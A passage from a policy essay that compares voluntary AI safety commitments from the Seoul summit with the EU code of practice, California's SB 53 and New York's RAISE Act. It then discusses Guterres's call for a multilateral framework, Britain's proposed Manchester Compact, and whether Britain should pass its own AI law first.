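| Seoul promise | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
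|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where needed | Publish it | Publish it |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Yes, chosen by the company | Yes, chosen by the company | Yes, chosen by the company |
| Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | No such duty | In the first version, later removed |
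| Explain changes to the framework | Report them to the AI Office | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | Much the same as California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The promise to publish a framework became law most easily, while the promise to hold back a dangerous model made less progress. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed it and brought the act close to California's. The EU code does limit the deployment of dangerous models, but the company still defines what risk is acceptable.

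The laws also cover different companies from the Seoul promise. Mistral AI never published the framework it promised, but it signed the European code, so it has to give one to the AI Office for any model above the Act's risk threshold. Meta published a framework but refused to sign the code.

The dates make it doubtful that the summit caused any of this. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day leaders issued the Seoul Declaration. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced an earlier bill requiring developers to write a safety protocol, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023. Companies, summit hosts and legislators were all drawing on an idea that was already circulating.

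The summits get little direct credit in the laws themselves. The AI Act requires drafters of the code to take account of "international approaches" without naming one. California's legislature did not credit Seoul when it noted in its findings that major developers had already volunteered to write and publish frameworks, which was the promise made there. It added that not all of them were reporting enough.

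This finding is still good evidence for one premise of the stepping-stone argument, that legislators can use a voluntary promise at home. Far more companies had frameworks a year after Seoul than before it, which made it harder for the industry to call the requirement unworkable. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill would formalise what leading developers already did. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code.

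Europe would have regulated frontier models without the summits, and California would probably have tried again after the veto. The summits therefore most likely contributed by making the laws easier to pass and more alike.

Turning a promise into law can also weaken the promise. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, so every firm commitment in it is now a legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise making fewer of them. This may explain some of the loosening that Zhu found in companies' frameworks, but nobody has shown that it does, and some of the loosening came before the law.

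There is also some evidence that declarations take the place of binding rules. Rishi Sunak announced before the Bletchley summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and three years later Britain still has no law on frontier models. The Trump administration has likewise preferred voluntary commitments such as the White House accord. But neither government seems to have wanted such a law, so the declarations gave them a respectable alternative rather than delaying a law that was on its way.

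At the international level, vague declarations have not led to binding rules. The summit texts became vaguer from Seoul to Paris to New Delhi, when they should have become firmer if the summits were steps towards a treaty. The Paris Call of November 2026 was firmer, but it had far fewer signatories.

### When states use soft law against each other

Both arguments assume that governments broadly want the same thing, but Shaffer and Pollack point out that they often don't. Soft and hard law tend to build on each other when powerful states agree. When those states disagree about who should bear the costs, each promotes the texts and forums that suit it, sometimes to undermine existing rules. Their main example is the long US-EU dispute over genetically modified food.

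Negotiations over a voluntary text can also become more contentious once it acquires legal weight, as happened with food standards. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body, had issued voluntary standards for decades. From 1995, World Trade Organization rules gave countries that followed them a strong defence in trade disputes. Delegates then had much more to lose, and votes on subjects such as hormones in beef became bitter and close.

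Something similar could happen with AI. California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards into its framework, so a testing standard that governments agree on only as guidance could affect what a company has to write. Declarations could influence companies in this way, but that also gives governments and companies a reason to fight over texts they would once have let through.

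### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

A proposal from November 2026 would take declarations further. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

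In September Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But it isn't clear that he wants a treaty on frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in a speech to the Security Council the day after the Barbados summit, he asked for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. For frontier models he asked for common baselines, common methods of verifying risks, and a "framework", which could be binding or not.

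The timetable is very short. UN members needed eleven months to settle the terms of the scientific panel and dialogue they had already promised to create. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, 2026), so a successor will have to do nearly all the work. Governments could write a general statement in a year, but a testing regime with independent oversight would take most of them longer, and the United States and China would have to support it.

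### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 after a meeting in Miami in December 2026. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it. So far, all four are too general to score above low on precision.

| Proposed guardrail | What would make it precise |
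|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A test that a system must pass before use |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | A definition of an incident and a deadline in hours or days |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | A named body with a right of access |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Probably nothing, since this is an aim |

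Burnham presented the guardrails as a way to start the discussion, and the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new standards before the Miami meeting. At the parliamentary hearing where he announced the plan, he suggested that the independent experts might be embedded within the AI labs (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). That would be a much stronger check than anything in the Paris Call, but the official summary doesn't mention it.

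Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, the month Guterres's year runs out. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a report by the news site Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight schedule among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which would differ from a G20 agreement.

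Britain may have to choose between three routes to binding rules, which Abbott and Snidal describe and Shaffer and Pollack summarise. States can begin with a vague treaty and add detail, as they did on ozone. They can also begin with a few members and admit more, or begin with a non-binding text and make it binding later. A G20 text would follow the third route, and the forest talks are a warning that this route can fail to produce binding rules if the main objection is sovereignty. A small group could agree on firmer terms, as Western Europe did on human rights, but it would not include the two countries that lead in AI.

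Another option is a treaty that is precise on some subjects and vague on others. Villalobos and Maas recommend this for AI because many framework conventions that began with only general duties have proved ineffective. Their example is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which had detailed rules on transport from the start and left the harder question of liability for later.

Incident reporting looks like the best topic on which to make declarations precise early. Guterres, Burnham, the Paris Call and the US–China agreement all mention it, and legislators have already had to write detailed rules. A developer must report a serious incident within 15 days in California, and will have 72 hours in New York. The European code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Diplomats could start from those rules instead of inventing their own.

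### Should a British law wait?

At the hearing, a member of parliament asked Burnham whether Britain would have an AI bill. Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the government has set no timetable for one. He also accepted that governments might need to introduce some safeguards before the 2027 summit.

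Britain has a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. The leading developers work across borders, and Britain is a smaller market than the European Union or the United States. A British law that differed from other countries' laws might impose costs without making models safer. If the G20 did agree on standards, Britain could write them into law once, rather than pass its own rules and revise them soon after.

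In most of the precedents, though, domestic rules came before international ones. The United States restricted CFC aerosols nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and the restriction gave its industry a reason to support a global rule. The European Union passed its AI Act before it ratified the Council of Europe's convention. Governments that already had a domestic law could offer it as a model and had a reason to want others to follow.

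Waiting makes even less sense for risks that the compact would not cover. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, mainly because of discrimination, loss of privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. An agreement on keeping advanced AI under human control would do little for someone a biased system had rejected for a job.

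The government may have another reason to put the international talks first. In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Waiting for a compact due in late 2027 postpones that argument, as the substitute theory would predict.

Britain could show its own commitment without waiting for anyone by ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention, which it has already signed.
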